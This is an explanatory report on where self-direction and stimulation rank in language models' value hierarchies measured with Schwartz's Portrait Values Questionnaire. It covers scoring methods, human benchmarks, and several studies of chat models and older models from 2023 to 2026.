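# Where openness-to-change values rank in language models' measured value hierarchies

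## The openness-to-change values and how a questionnaire ranks them

In psychology, a value is a broad goal, such as security, independence or the welfare of others, that a person treats as important across many situations. Most people recognise much the same values but rank them differently. Psychologists call this ranking a value hierarchy and measure it with questionnaires. In recent years, researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and ranked the values by the models' answers.

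Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, groups two of the values in those rankings, self-direction and stimulation, as *openness to change*. Self-direction means valuing independent thought and action, including creativity. Stimulation means valuing excitement, novelty and challenge. The question is where they rank relative to benevolence (care for people one is close to), conformity and security. The two need separate answers because people on average rank self-direction near the top and stimulation below the middle, and chat models often do the same.

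Schwartz's theory is also the usual choice in research on people. The scoping review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* counted 34 articles that used it, compared with 13 on filial piety and 10 on moral foundations.

### Ten values on a circle

In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, a chapter for the European Social Survey, Schwartz derives ten basic values from three requirements of human life: the needs of the organism, the demands of social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. Self-direction comes from the organism's need for mastery and the need for autonomy in dealing with others. Conformity comes from the need for people who live together to restrain impulses that would hurt others, because otherwise neither their interactions nor their group would last.

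The table lists the ten values roughly in their order around the circle. The last column gives the finer division that Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues proposed in *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012).

| Group | Value | Central goal | Division in the nineteen-value version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
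| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | None |
| Border | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | None |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards | None |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, control of people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Rules; interpersonal |
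| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and ideas | None |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of people close by | Caring; dependability |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; tolerance; nature |

The list forms a circle, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbouring values share a motivation, so one action can serve both. Values on opposite sides conflict. For example, pursuing novelty tends to undermine the customs that tradition protects. Two oppositions summarise the circle: openness to change versus conservation, and self-enhancement versus self-transcendence. Schwartz reports this basic structure in samples from 67 nations.

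The circle also helps predict behaviour. People who highly value stimulation, or its neighbours on the circle, self-direction and hedonism, are more willing to adopt innovations such as the internet than people who put conformity, tradition and security first.

Self-direction and stimulation are neighbouring values, but in human data they relate differently to other measures. Among 395 German respondents, belief in discipline and obedience to authority correlated at -0.40 with self-direction but only -0.08 with stimulation. Among 3,210 South Africans, scores on the Change Seeker Index, a scale of sensation-seeking, correlated more strongly with stimulation (0.37) than with self-direction (0.17). Someone who resists being told what to think may have little appetite for adventure. Self-direction's other neighbour is universalism, so a respondent can score high on both, and fit the theory well,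 without caring for novelty at all.

The nineteen-value version splits self-direction into self-direction in thought, the freedom to cultivate one's own ideas and abilities, and self-direction in action, the freedom to decide what one does. It keeps stimulation as a single value. It also adds *face* (protecting one's public image) and *humility* (recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things), which lie on the borders between groups of values.

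Hedonism shares the self-interest of achievement and power and the taste for new experience that marks stimulation, so Schwartz's diagrams put it on the border between self-enhancement and openness to change. Researchers who sort the values into four groups have to place it in one or the other. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, assigned it to openness to change because it correlated more closely with that group than with self-enhancement in most of their cultural groups. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, counts hedonism within openness in the text but leaves it on the border in the table. *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* (2025) also includes it in openness. Two studies can therefore report different openness-to-change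 scores from identical answers, so this report lists hedonism separately below.

### Creativity and adaptability

Creativity is a small part of Schwartz's theory. Respondents to his older instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey, rate abstract words as guiding principles in their lives. Creativity is one of five that represent self-direction, along with freedom, independent, curious and choosing one's own goals. The later portrait questionnaires instead describe a person for whom "thinking up new ideas and being creative" is important and who likes to do things in an original way.

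The creativity item's share of the self-direction score depends on the version of the questionnaire. It makes up half the score in the European Social Survey's 21-item version, which has only two self-direction items, and less in longer versions. In those, a high score can come mostly from items about freedom and choosing for oneself, so a claim that a respondent "values creativity" needs the answer to the creativity item itself. In the nineteen-value version, creativity falls under self-direction in thought. *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues, 2024) describes this value as thinking creatively and independently, while Schwartz and Cieciuch define it by freedom to develop one's ideas and do not mention creativity.

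Valuing creativity is also different from being creative. *Domains of Everyday Creativity and Personal Values* measured Russian respondents' values with a questionnaire and their creative activities, such as making films or websites, on a separate scale before relating one to the other. Similarly, a language model's rating of the creativity portrait does not measure how original its stories are.

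Adaptability does not appear in the ten value definitions, the nineteen, or the words Schwartz uses to mark each value. This makes sense because a value in his theory is a goal, while adaptability is closer to a capacity to adjust when circumstances change. A person might adjust readily because they find change exciting, which would fit stimulation, or because other people expect it, which would fit conformity, on the opposite side of the circle. No combination of Schwartz scores will separate those cases. A claim that a model is adaptable, or prizes adaptability, needs another measure. The Change Seeker Index would not be suitable either, because it measures appetite for change rather than skill in coping with it.

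### From ratings to ranks

Most of the model studies use some version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ. Each item describes what matters to a person, without using the word "value", and the respondent rates how much they resemble that person. *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)*, a paper on two abridged questionnaires, gives "She likes to take risks. She is always looking for adventures" as its sample item for stimulation. Schwartz chose the indirect form because people can recognise their values in someone else even if they have never put them into words.

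The two most important versions are the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-RR. The PVQ-40 measures the ten values with 40 items, most of them two sentences long. The PVQ-RR has 57 one-sentence items, three for each of the nineteen values, and its scores can also be combined into scores for the ten. The shorter items avoid a common survey problem, in which a respondent agrees with half of an item and rejects the other half. Internal reliability is the degree to which items for the same value draw consistent answers, and its maximum is 1. In Schwartz's repository, the average for the ten value scores is 0.64 for the PVQ-40 and 0.77 for the PVQ-RR. The PVQ-RR also separated all ten values in 80 per cent of the samples that Schwartz examined, compared with 44 per cent for the PVQ-40.

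Ratings run from 1, "not like me at all", to 6, "very much like me". Four of the six steps express some similarity and two express dissimilarity, because people tend to see most values as good and give them high ratings. GESIS, a German social science institute, documents the 21-item version with the scale reversed, so that 1 is "very much like me" and 6 is "not like me at all". Anyone comparing studies needs to check the direction of each scale, because missing a reversal would invert the value hierarchy.

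Scoring takes three steps. The analyst averages the ratings on the items for each value, then subtracts the respondent's average rating over all items, and finally sorts the results:

*centred score of a value = mean rating on that value's items − mean rating on all items*

This subtraction, called mean-centring, corrects for respondents who rate everything high or everything low, and it leaves a measure of relative priority. Schwartz wants relative priority because most choices set values against each other, so what matters is how important a value is compared with its competitors. The scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), specifies which analyses should use centring and which should not.

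An invented respondent shows the procedure. The ratings below are made up, and the calculation gives each of the ten values equal weight.

| Value | Average rating | Centred score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 5.9 | +1.5 | 1 |
| Benevolence | 5.8 | +1.4 | 2 |
| **Self-direction** | **5.7** | **+1.3** | **3** |
| Security | 4.8 | +0.4 | 4 |
| Conformity | 4.5 | +0.1 | 5 |
| Achievement | 4.2 | -0.2 | 6 |
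| **Stimulation** | **4.0** | **-0.4** | **7** |
| Hedonism | 3.8 | -0.6 | 8 |
| Tradition | 3.3 | -1.1 | 9 |
| Power | 2.0 | -2.4 | 10 |

This respondent's ten ratings average 4.4. Of the openness values, self-direction ranks third, 1.3 points above that average, and stimulation ranks seventh, 0.4 points below it. Two conservation values, security and conformity, rank between them.

Averaging the two values into a single openness score gives 4.85, or +0.45 after centring, a little above security. A reader who saw only that figure would conclude that the respondent cares moderately about openness to change, although the respondent doesn't care moderately about either value. Counting hedonism as a third value lowers the score to 4.5, or +0.1, level with conformity, even though the respondent's answers are the same.

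Centring subtracts the same amount from all of a respondent's value scores, so it doesn't change their order, but it can change how respondents compare with each other. Suppose a second invented respondent rates stimulation at 4.6 but averages 5.2 across the questionnaire. Their raw rating is higher than the first respondent's 4.0, but their centred score is lower (-0.6 against -0.4), so stimulation is a lower relative priority for them.

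Centring makes every score depend on all the others. If the first respondent raised power from 2.0 to 5.0, the average would rise to 4.7 and stimulation's centred score would drop from -0.4 to -0.7, even though its raw rating stayed at 4.0. A reported fall in a value is therefore worth checking against the raw ratings.

Ranks also hide the size of the differences between scores. In the table, universalism and benevolence differ by 0.1 and self-direction and security by 0.9, but each gap counts as one place. The PVQ-RR has three items per value, so a one-point change on one item moves a value's average by a third of a point, enough to reorder values with similar averages.

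The nineteen PVQ-RR values carry equal weight, with three items each. Merging them into ten makes the weights unequal. Universalism then has nine items and stimulation has three, so an average over all items gives more weight to universalism.

### The human benchmark

Schwartz and Cieciuch gathered PVQ-RR answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups between 2017 and 2020. They calculated each value's average centred score within each group, then took the median across groups, so the 226 Romanians counted as much as the 6,867 Americans. Researchers usually compare language models with the resulting order.

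| Rank | Value | Median centred score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benevolence: caring | 0.794 |
| 2 | Benevolence: dependability | 0.726 |
| **3** | **Self-direction: action** | **0.597** |
| **4** | **Self-direction: thought** | **0.582** |
| 5 | Universalism: concern | 0.502 |
| 6 | Universalism: tolerance | 0.370 |
| 7 | Security: societal | 0.322 |
| 8 | Security: personal | 0.281 |
| 9 | Hedonism | 0.228 |
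| 10 | Achievement | 0.078 |
| 11 | Face | 0.047 |
| 12 | Universalism: nature | -0.105 |
| **13** | **Stimulation** | **-0.110** |
| 14 | Conformity: interpersonal | -0.162 |
| 15 | Humility | -0.205 |
| 16 | Conformity: rules | -0.257 |
| 17 | Tradition | -0.719 |
| 18 | Power: resources | -1.332 |
| 19 | Power: dominance | -1.403 |

Both forms of self-direction rank behind benevolence and ahead of security and conformity. Stimulation ranks behind both forms of security and just ahead of both forms of conformity. The two forms of self-direction are only 0.015 apart, too little to make much of which one ranks third. The gap between self-direction and stimulation is much larger, at about 0.7 of a scale point, and does not come from a few unusual groups. Three quarters of the groups gave stimulation an average of 0.005 or less, and three quarters gave self-direction in thought 0.388 or more.

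Self-direction also ranks above stimulation on older instruments. Schwartz compared the Schwartz Value Survey with a version of the PVQ among Israeli students. Self-direction came first of ten values on the survey and second on the PVQ, while stimulation came seventh on both.

Schwartz and Cieciuch warn against treating their figures as norms. Most of the samples were convenience samples, and the data failed a test called scalar invariance, which checks whether the same score reflects the same priority in every group. Comparisons of average scores between groups can therefore mislead. The data passed a weaker test for most values, and on that basis they allow comparisons of the order of values. This makes the benchmark more suitable as a ranking than as a set of target scores. The three items for self-direction in thought, the half of self-direction that includes creativity, reached the study's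 reliability threshold in only 35 of the 49 groups.

### Giving the questionnaire to a language model

Developers first train a language model to predict text from very large collections of writing, which produces a *base model*. They then train it further on instructions, human preferences or both, which produces an *aligned model*. The "chat" and "instruct" models that the public uses are aligned models.

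There is no standard way to give a language model a PVQ, and the wording varies even among studies that use the same questionnaire. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues told four chat models that their creators had designed them with a certain personality style, then asked them to rate how well each statement reflected that style. They ran all 57 items ten times per model and averaged the results. The two sample items they quote have two sentences each, which matches the older PVQ but not Schwartz's description of the PVQ-RR.

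In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) stayed closer to the instructions given to people. Their basic prompt had the model rate how much the person described "is like you", with all 57 items in one session. They repeated this 300 times for each of six models at each of two randomness settings. They also tried persona prompts, which instruct the model to answer as a particular person, such as someone with a given name or a given age and job. Answers to these prompts describe the persona, so a ranking drawn from them doesn't show how the model answers as itself.

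The two teams also compare models with people differently. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues tested whether each centred score was above or below the human median for that value. A score above the median doesn't mean that the value ranks high in the model's own hierarchy. For example, a stimulation score of 0.0 would exceed the human median of -0.110, but stimulation could still rank in the lower half of that model's values. This approach also depends on the levels of the human scores, about which Schwartz and Cieciuch urge the most caution.

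Rozen and colleagues compared whole rankings, using Spearman's rank correlation. For *n* values without ties, where *d* is the difference between a value's two ranks,

*ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)*

The rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and -1 when one is the reverse of the other. It is suited to comparing whole hierarchies but is a poor guide to the position of any single value. For example, if stimulation moves from thirteenth place to third in the human order of nineteen values, the ten values it passes each drop one place. The squared differences in rank add up to 110, and the correlation with the original order is still 0.90. A model could match people that closely overall with stimulation ten places out of position, so a claim about openness to change has to be based on the individual ranks of self-direction and stimulation.

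## What chat models report about themselves on Schwartz questionnaires

Chat models from 2023 and 2024 mostly rank the openness-to-change values as people do, with self-direction high and stimulation low. Thinner evidence on models from 2025 and 2026 suggests that they rank self-direction lower, behind conformity as well as benevolence. Both results depend on the prompts, because researchers have seldom asked a model to rate the questionnaire's portraits without telling it whose values to describe. In one study, the models described what their creators intended. In another, they mostly answered as invented people, and in the most recent, they compared the portraits with their training guidelines.

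### What the creators intended

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues tested the commercial versions of Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in August 2023, using default settings. They prompted each model ten times and asked about the personality its creators intended, because they held that language models have no values of their own to report. A high self-direction score in this study is therefore a model's account of its developer's intentions, and nobody checked those accounts with the developers. The results changed very little when the researchers reworded the prompt slightly and ran it another ten times.

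Of the four models, all but GPT-3.5 scored above the human median on self-direction. According to the abstract, all four prioritised self-direction, but the results section supports this for only three. All four scored above the median on universalism and below it on achievement, power and face. Three scored below the median on security, with GPT-3.5 the exception on societal security. On benevolence and conformity, some models scored higher than people and others lower. Results for stimulation appear only in a heatmap and a supplementary table.

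These comparisons with people do not give ranks, and they give little information about the size of the difference. The researchers used a one-sample *t*-test, which divides the distance from the human median by a measure of how much the runs vary. A tiny difference can therefore count as significant if the model answers almost identically every time. In an invented example, a model averages 0.70 for self-direction in thought over ten runs, against the human median of 0.58. If the runs have a standard deviation of 0.05, *t* is 7.6, far above the study's threshold of 2.53. If the standard deviation is 0.30, *t* is 1.3 and the same difference is not significant.

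Hadar-Shoval and colleagues then tested the models on two dilemmas from mental health care, running each dilemma ten times per model. The models chose universalism over power in all 40 runs of the first dilemma and self-direction over tradition in all 40 runs of the second. The researchers take this as evidence that the questionnaire scores predict choices.

That evidence is weak, at least for self-direction. GPT-3.5 chose self-direction ten times out of ten although its self-direction score was not reliably above the human median, so the choice did not track the difference between the models. When every run ends the same way, there is no variation for a score to predict. People rank self-direction third and fourth of nineteen values and tradition seventeenth, so a respondent with ordinary priorities would probably have made the same choice. A harder test would have set self-direction against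 benevolence or security. Neither dilemma involved stimulation.

### Whether self-direction and stimulation rise together

In the pooled data of Hadar-Shoval and colleagues, self-direction and stimulation had a correlation of -0.47, although Schwartz's theory predicts a positive one because the two values are neighbours on his circle. Stimulation otherwise fitted the theory, correlating strongly with its other neighbour, hedonism (0.78), and negatively with conformity (-0.56). Self-direction fitted less well, as it had no correlation with its other neighbour, universalism, and a slightly positive one with conformity (0.20), which is on the opposite side of the circle. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues present the correlations as support for the theory and do not discuss the negative one between the two openness values.

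The correlation of -0.47 is hard to interpret because the 40 pooled questionnaires came from only four models, each answering ten times. If one model always rated self-direction high and stimulation low, and another did the opposite, pooling their runs would produce a strong negative correlation even if the two values were unrelated within each model. The four models did differ clearly from each other, since a statistical procedure that looks for group differences could separate them by their value profiles. The correlation may therefore reflect little more than four data points. Chance would rarely produce a correlation of -0.47 among 40 independent respondents, but with only four, a correlation has to be larger than 0.95 in size to pass the usual 5 per cent test.

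Mean-centring also biases correlations between values slightly downward. After centring, ten unrelated values with equal weights and equal variation would correlate at about -0.11 with each other.

A few months later, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024), in *Embedded values-like shape ethical reasoning of large language models*, ran the questionnaire again on the same four products, 20 times each. This time the correlation between self-direction and stimulation was -0.08, about what centring alone would produce. (The table gives a sample of 40, although the methods section describes 80 runs.) But stimulation still correlated with hedonism (0.62), and self-direction still correlated weakly with conformity (0.28).

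So self-direction and stimulation did not rise together in either round, but the evidence that one falls as the other rises comes from a single round, which tested four models. The difference in their average ratings is a separate matter. People also rate self-direction well above stimulation, which is compatible with the two values being neighbours, because a person who cares more than others about both can still care far more about independence than about excitement.

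### Six models answering as other people

Rozen and colleagues report scores that show how each value ranks. They tested GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. Besides the plain questionnaire instruction, they used four persona prompts, which described someone by a title and surname, demographic details, a short biography that the model had written, or a "value anchor".

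A value anchor describes a person with one stated priority. For self-direction in thought, the priority is "developing your own original ideas and opinions"; for stimulation, it is "having an exciting life; having all sorts of new experiences". The phrases come from a different values questionnaire, so that the prompt would not repeat the items the model had to rate. The averages describe a population of these personas.

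The table ranks the values by their printed mean scores under this prompt at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. By these scores, the caring form of benevolence is second for GPT-4, although the article's text lists it as third.

| Value | People | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-direction: action** | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
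| **Self-direction: thought** | 4 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| **Stimulation** | 13 | 16 | 10 | 15 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Hedonism | 9 | 14 | 9 | 16 | 16 | 15 | 13 |
| Benevolence: caring | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Benevolence: dependability | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Security: personal | 8 | 9 | 14 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Security: societal | 7 | 8 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Conformity: rules | 16 | 12 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 7 | 7 |
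| Conformity: interpersonal | 14 | 15 | 13 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 14 |

Self-direction in action ranks between first and seventh, ahead of both forms of security and both forms of conformity in every model. Self-direction in thought, which includes creativity, does not always rank ahead of them. It ranks eleventh in Llama 3.1 8B, behind both forms of security, and in Gemma 2 27B it has the same rounded score as conformity to rules. Caring for people close to oneself ranks above both forms of self-direction in four of the six models. In the two smallest models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, self-direction in action ranks highest of the three.

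Stimulation ranks between tenth and sixteenth. Only Gemini Pro ranks it above either form of security. Four models also rank it below both forms of conformity, whereas people rank it just above them. Hedonism is close to stimulation in most of the models, so counting it as part of openness to change would lower the group's score further.

The centred scores show how large the gap is.

| Respondent | Self-direction: action | Self-direction: thought | Stimulation | Action minus stimulation |
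|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (median) | 0.60 | 0.58 | -0.11 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.70 | -0.48 | 1.07 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.88 | 1.33 | -0.07 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.24 | -0.59 | 1.59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.48 | -0.15 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.55 | 0.90 | -0.27 | 1.82 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.84 | 0.30 | -0.49 | 1.33 |

All six models score self-direction in action above stimulation by a wider margin than people do. GPT-4's score for self-direction in action is almost exactly the human median, but the value ranks seventh for GPT-4 instead of third because GPT-4 gave higher scores to all three forms of universalism.

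Raising the temperature to 0.7 did not change the rank of self-direction in action in any of the six models, and it moved stimulation in only one, by one place. The value-anchor ranking is therefore stable as a measurement, but this stability does not establish whether it reflects the models themselves.

### How far the personas shape the ranking

The value-anchor average depends partly on which anchors are included. There are twenty, one for each of the nineteen values and one for animal welfare. Five describe benevolence or universalism, and animal welfare is close to universalism, so the prompt puts many caring personas into the population. This could help explain why universalism overtakes self-direction in some models. It does not explain well why stimulation ranks low, because stimulation has its own anchor, as each form of self-direction does.

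In this population, the scores largely follow the circular order the theory predicts. Rozen and colleagues averaged the scores at each distance from the anchored value around the circle. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbours slightly lower, and values on the opposite side lowest. The curve was close to a sine wave in every model except Gemma 2 9B. A persona that prizes independent action will therefore generally score stimulation higher than usual too. The two values can rise and fall together across personas even though stimulation is far lower on average, and people's answers show the same pattern.

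The surname prompt is a useful check because a surname gives the model much less information about a person's values than an anchor does. With this prompt at temperature 0, both forms of self-direction ranked in the top seven for every model and stimulation ranked between twelfth and fifteenth, so the gap between self-direction and stimulation does not depend on telling the model what to value.

GPT-4's answers to this prompt also show that a rank can be uninformative. Six values tied at a centred score of 0.66: both forms of self-direction, both forms of benevolence, and two of the three forms of universalism. Self-direction could therefore be ranked joint first or sixth, and societal security was only 0.02 of a scale point behind at 0.64. The six values probably tied because GPT-4 gave every one of their items the top rating of 6, in which case the questionnaire could not register any preference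 between them. Stimulation's rank is more informative because it came fifteenth at -0.10, about three quarters of a point below the tied values.

Gemini Pro's ranking under the surname prompt depended heavily on the temperature. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 moved self-direction in action from seventh to first of nineteen values, and the caring form of benevolence from third to thirteenth. Stimulation fell to eighteenth while hedonism rose to fourth, so combining the two into one openness score would have hidden the change.

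The prompt also affects which form of self-direction ranks higher. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 9B scored action above thought when prompted with value anchors, but below it when prompted with surnames. These data therefore support a high rank for self-direction as a whole better than a high rank for creativity.

The plain prompt, which comes closest to asking a model about itself, gave the least satisfactory results. With this prompt, GPT-4's ranking barely matched the human one, although many other combinations of model and prompt had rank correlations above 0.8. The article gives detailed rankings only for the value-anchor and surname prompts, so it does not show where GPT-4 ranked self-direction or stimulation without a persona.

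With the plain prompt, a model that receives the same instruction 300 times at temperature 0 also tends to repeat its answers, which leaves no pattern of variation to compare with the human circle. Rozen and colleagues measured the mismatch between the arrangement of values in the model data and in the human data. For Gemini Pro at temperature 0, it was 0.87 with the plain prompt and 0.11 with value anchors. They report that plain prompting led either to almost no variation or to inconsistent answers on items for the same value, and conclude that language models "cannot be treated as 'individuals'" with coherent priorities.

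### Models that were not chatbots

Not all language models share the chat models' preference for self-direction over stimulation. In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) gave the PVQ-RR to six English language models of an older type, including DeBERTa, BART and DistilRoBERTa. These models are not conversational assistants, so the researchers used zero-shot classification. They presented each item with the possible answers, obtained the model's probability that each answer followed from the item, and combined the probabilities into a score for each value. They left out GPT-3, GPT-4 and ChatGPT because generated answers vary from run to run and a company can alter a model's output without telling users.

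Most of the six models scored low on most values. DistilRoBERTa scored higher on hedonism and stimulation and, to a lesser extent, benevolence. It scored low on self-direction, so its profile looks almost like the reverse of the chat models' pattern. DeBERTa scored high on achievement, and its multilingual version scored about the same on all ten values. The article shows the scores only in charts, so the values can't be ranked precisely.

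The comparison cannot show that the training that turns a language model into a chatbot caused the difference, because the scoring method changed along with the models. A probability that one sentence follows from another may behave quite differently from a rating that a chatbot writes out. The comparison does show that the PVQ-RR does not lead every language model to score high on self-direction and low on stimulation.

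### Models from 2025 and 2026

Developers have since replaced all of the models above. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer ones: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and two each from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen series and ByteDance's Doubao series. Each model rated the 40 portraits of the PVQ-40 once, at temperature 0.

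The researchers wanted a baseline from which to measure how priorities shift when values conflict, and they report the shifts without printing the questionnaire scores. For six of the ten values, their other figures allow an approximate reconstruction. An appendix gives each model's scores in the conflict scenarios, and the main text gives the average shift from questionnaire to conflict, so subtraction recovers the starting point:

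*questionnaire score = conflict score − shift*

For self-direction, the average conflict score is 0.85 after centring across the ten values. Subtracting the reported shift of +0.65 gives a questionnaire score of 0.20. The other scores in the table come from the same calculation.

| Value | Reconstructed questionnaire score, average of ten models |
|---|---|
| Universalism | +1.98 |
| Conformity | +1.40 |
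| Benevolence | +0.98 |
| **Self-direction** | **+0.20** |
| Tradition | -0.43 |
| Power | -1.75 |

On these figures, self-direction ranks fourth at best. It scores below benevolence, as it does among people, but also 1.2 points below conformity, which people rank well below self-direction. By contrast, no model in the value-anchor table above ranked either form of conformity ahead of self-direction in action.

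The other four values are stimulation, hedonism, achievement and security. Centred scores add up to zero, so these four must average about -0.6, but the printed figures don't give their individual scores. If security scored above zero, the other three would average below -0.79, which would be consistent with a low rank for stimulation but wouldn't establish it. The figures also don't show whether self-direction ranks above or below security.

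These averages also hide any differences between the ten models, and they may not consist of the models' own ratings. Zhang and colleagues describe the profiles as "model-judged", which seems to mean that GPT-4o rated how strongly each answer expressed the value. They found correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 between GPT-4o's ratings and the models' own on the questionnaire. Correlations that high support the broad order of the values but are weaker evidence for small gaps between them.

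The prompt may explain the high conformity score more simply than any change in the models. Zhang and colleagues told each model to compare the person in the portrait with its "operating principles and alignment directives". They barred it from replying that it is an AI without feelings, and gave helpfulness, safety and neutrality as examples of guidelines to consider. A model that judges itself by the rules it was trained on can be expected to agree with a portrait of someone who follows rules even when nobody is watching. Another conformity portrait, of someone who is always polite and tries never to irritate others, also describes a customer-service chatbot fairly well.

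Two of the four self-direction items describe a person who is creative or curious, and an assistant can easily claim both. The other two describe someone who makes their own decisions and relies on themselves. A developer that wants its model to follow instructions is unlikely to include those traits in its guidelines. The middling average of 0.20 could therefore combine high ratings for creativity with low ones for independence. This is a guess until someone publishes the item scores, but it matters for any claim about creativity, because only one of the four items measures it.

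The wording of the items may also affect the ratings. The creativity portrait uses the words "creative" and "original", which make its subject obvious. A model that has learned that creativity is desirable in an assistant could rate the portrait highly for that reason alone. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), which disputes that such ratings describe how a model behaves, pairs this portrait with a version that has fewer cues, about a person who prefers to work out their own way of doing a task.

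Other recent studies frame the task differently, which could affect self-direction scores. One prompt in *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), which also uses the PVQ-40, has the model answer as an individual reflecting on its "current internal state and preferences". Another prompt has it consider the values typically associated with its responses and behaviour. Neither instructs the model to refer to its training guidelines, as Zhang and colleagues' prompt does, so comparing the prompts on the same models would show how much of the conformity score comes from that instruction.

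*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, is the largest recent study and uses a different instrument, the 57-item Schwartz Value Survey. Zhang and Han gave the questionnaire to 30 models from ten developers, testing six of them in Chinese as well as English, and collected more than 50,000 answers. Creativity and freedom are separate items on the questionnaire, so a table of item scores could show whether current models value new ideas more than deciding for themselves.

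## Differences between developers and model families

Chatbots from different companies answer value questionnaires differently, as the four tested in 2023 did. It is harder to show that the company is the reason, or that self-direction and stimulation differ in particular. A direct comparison of Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek reports these two values only as part of a larger group of values. A much bigger study ranks stimulation first for most leading models, which contradicts the PVQ results, but this ranking is probably due more to the study's questions than to the models.

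### Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek on the PVQ-40

Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the PVQ-40 to Google's Gemini 2.0, OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The models got the same instruction as people, which asks how much each person described "is or is not like you". Segerer expected DeepSeek R1 to put more weight on benevolence and universalism than the other two, and less on achievement and power, because Chinese training data might carry collectivist values. None of the hypotheses concerned openness to change.

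The article gives no separate scores for self-direction and stimulation. It combines them with hedonism, so only four of the ten openness items measure self-direction. Segerer analysed the ratings with a Bayesian ordinal regression, which estimates how likely an item is to receive a higher rating:

*P(rating ≤ k) = logit⁻¹(τₖ − η)*

Here τₖ is the threshold between ratings *k* and *k* + 1, and η is the sum of the coefficients that apply to an item. A positive coefficient makes high ratings more likely. Gemini's openness ratings are the baseline, for which η is zero.

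| Coefficient | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence items | 1.27 | 0.67 to 1.90 |
| Self-enhancement items | -0.49 | -1.13 to 0.12 |
| Conservation items | 0.00 | -0.44 to 0.44 |
| ChatGPT | 0.48 | 0.06 to 0.92 |
| DeepSeek | -0.38 | -0.92 to 0.19 |
| DeepSeek × self-transcendence | 0.35 | -0.71 to 1.40 |
| DeepSeek × self-enhancement | -2.08 | -5.28 to -0.10 |

As a group, the openness values rank below self-transcendence and level with conservation. According to the printed formula, the odds of a higher rating were about 3.5 times as high for a self-transcendence item as for an openness item.

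The interval for ChatGPT excludes zero, but the coefficient applies to all 40 items, so it reflects a general tendency to give higher ratings than Gemini, which mean-centring removes. It does not show whether ChatGPT gives openness a higher relative priority than Gemini does, because the regression has no interaction term between ChatGPT and a value group.

DeepSeek has such terms for self-transcendence and self-enhancement but not for conservation, so its coefficient of -0.38 covers openness and conservation items together. The interval includes zero, but combining the two groups may understate a real difference in openness. In Segerer's chart of average ratings, DeepSeek is well below the other two systems on openness but close to them on conservation.

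The article mentions no repeated runs. If each system answered once, the analysis is based on 120 ratings in total, and the intervals do not show how much a system's answers would change if it were asked again.

Gemini's openness average may combine very high and very low ratings. The thresholds and the printed formula imply that Gemini would give about 42 per cent of openness items the lowest rating and 27 per cent the highest, leaving less than a third for the four ratings in between. A model would produce a split like that if it rated items about creativity and independence high and items about excitement and pleasure low. This inference is weak because the same thresholds also apply to the other value groups. Segerer published the individual ratings in a spreadsheet, so anyone could calculate self-direction and stimulation separately.

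Segerer's article also raises an alternative to its cultural explanation, that the companies may have trained their chatbots to describe themselves differently. DeepSeek explained its low self-enhancement ratings by writing that, as an AI, it has no personal goals or ambitions. Gemini treated giving useful answers as a kind of success and chose "a little like me". A chatbot that denies having ambitions because it is an AI could also deny wanting excitement, which would lower its stimulation score for reasons unrelated to Chinese culture.

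Earlier evidence for a cultural divide is also weak. According to *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), Liu and colleagues found individualist values in GPT-3.5 and Gemini and collectivist values in two Chinese models, ChatGLM-2 and Ernie. But their only human benchmark was 30 Chinese university students, whom they used as a proxy for Western people. The 2025 paper's subtitle states the opposite conclusion, that US values persist in Chinese models.

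### A ranking of 106 models from survey questions

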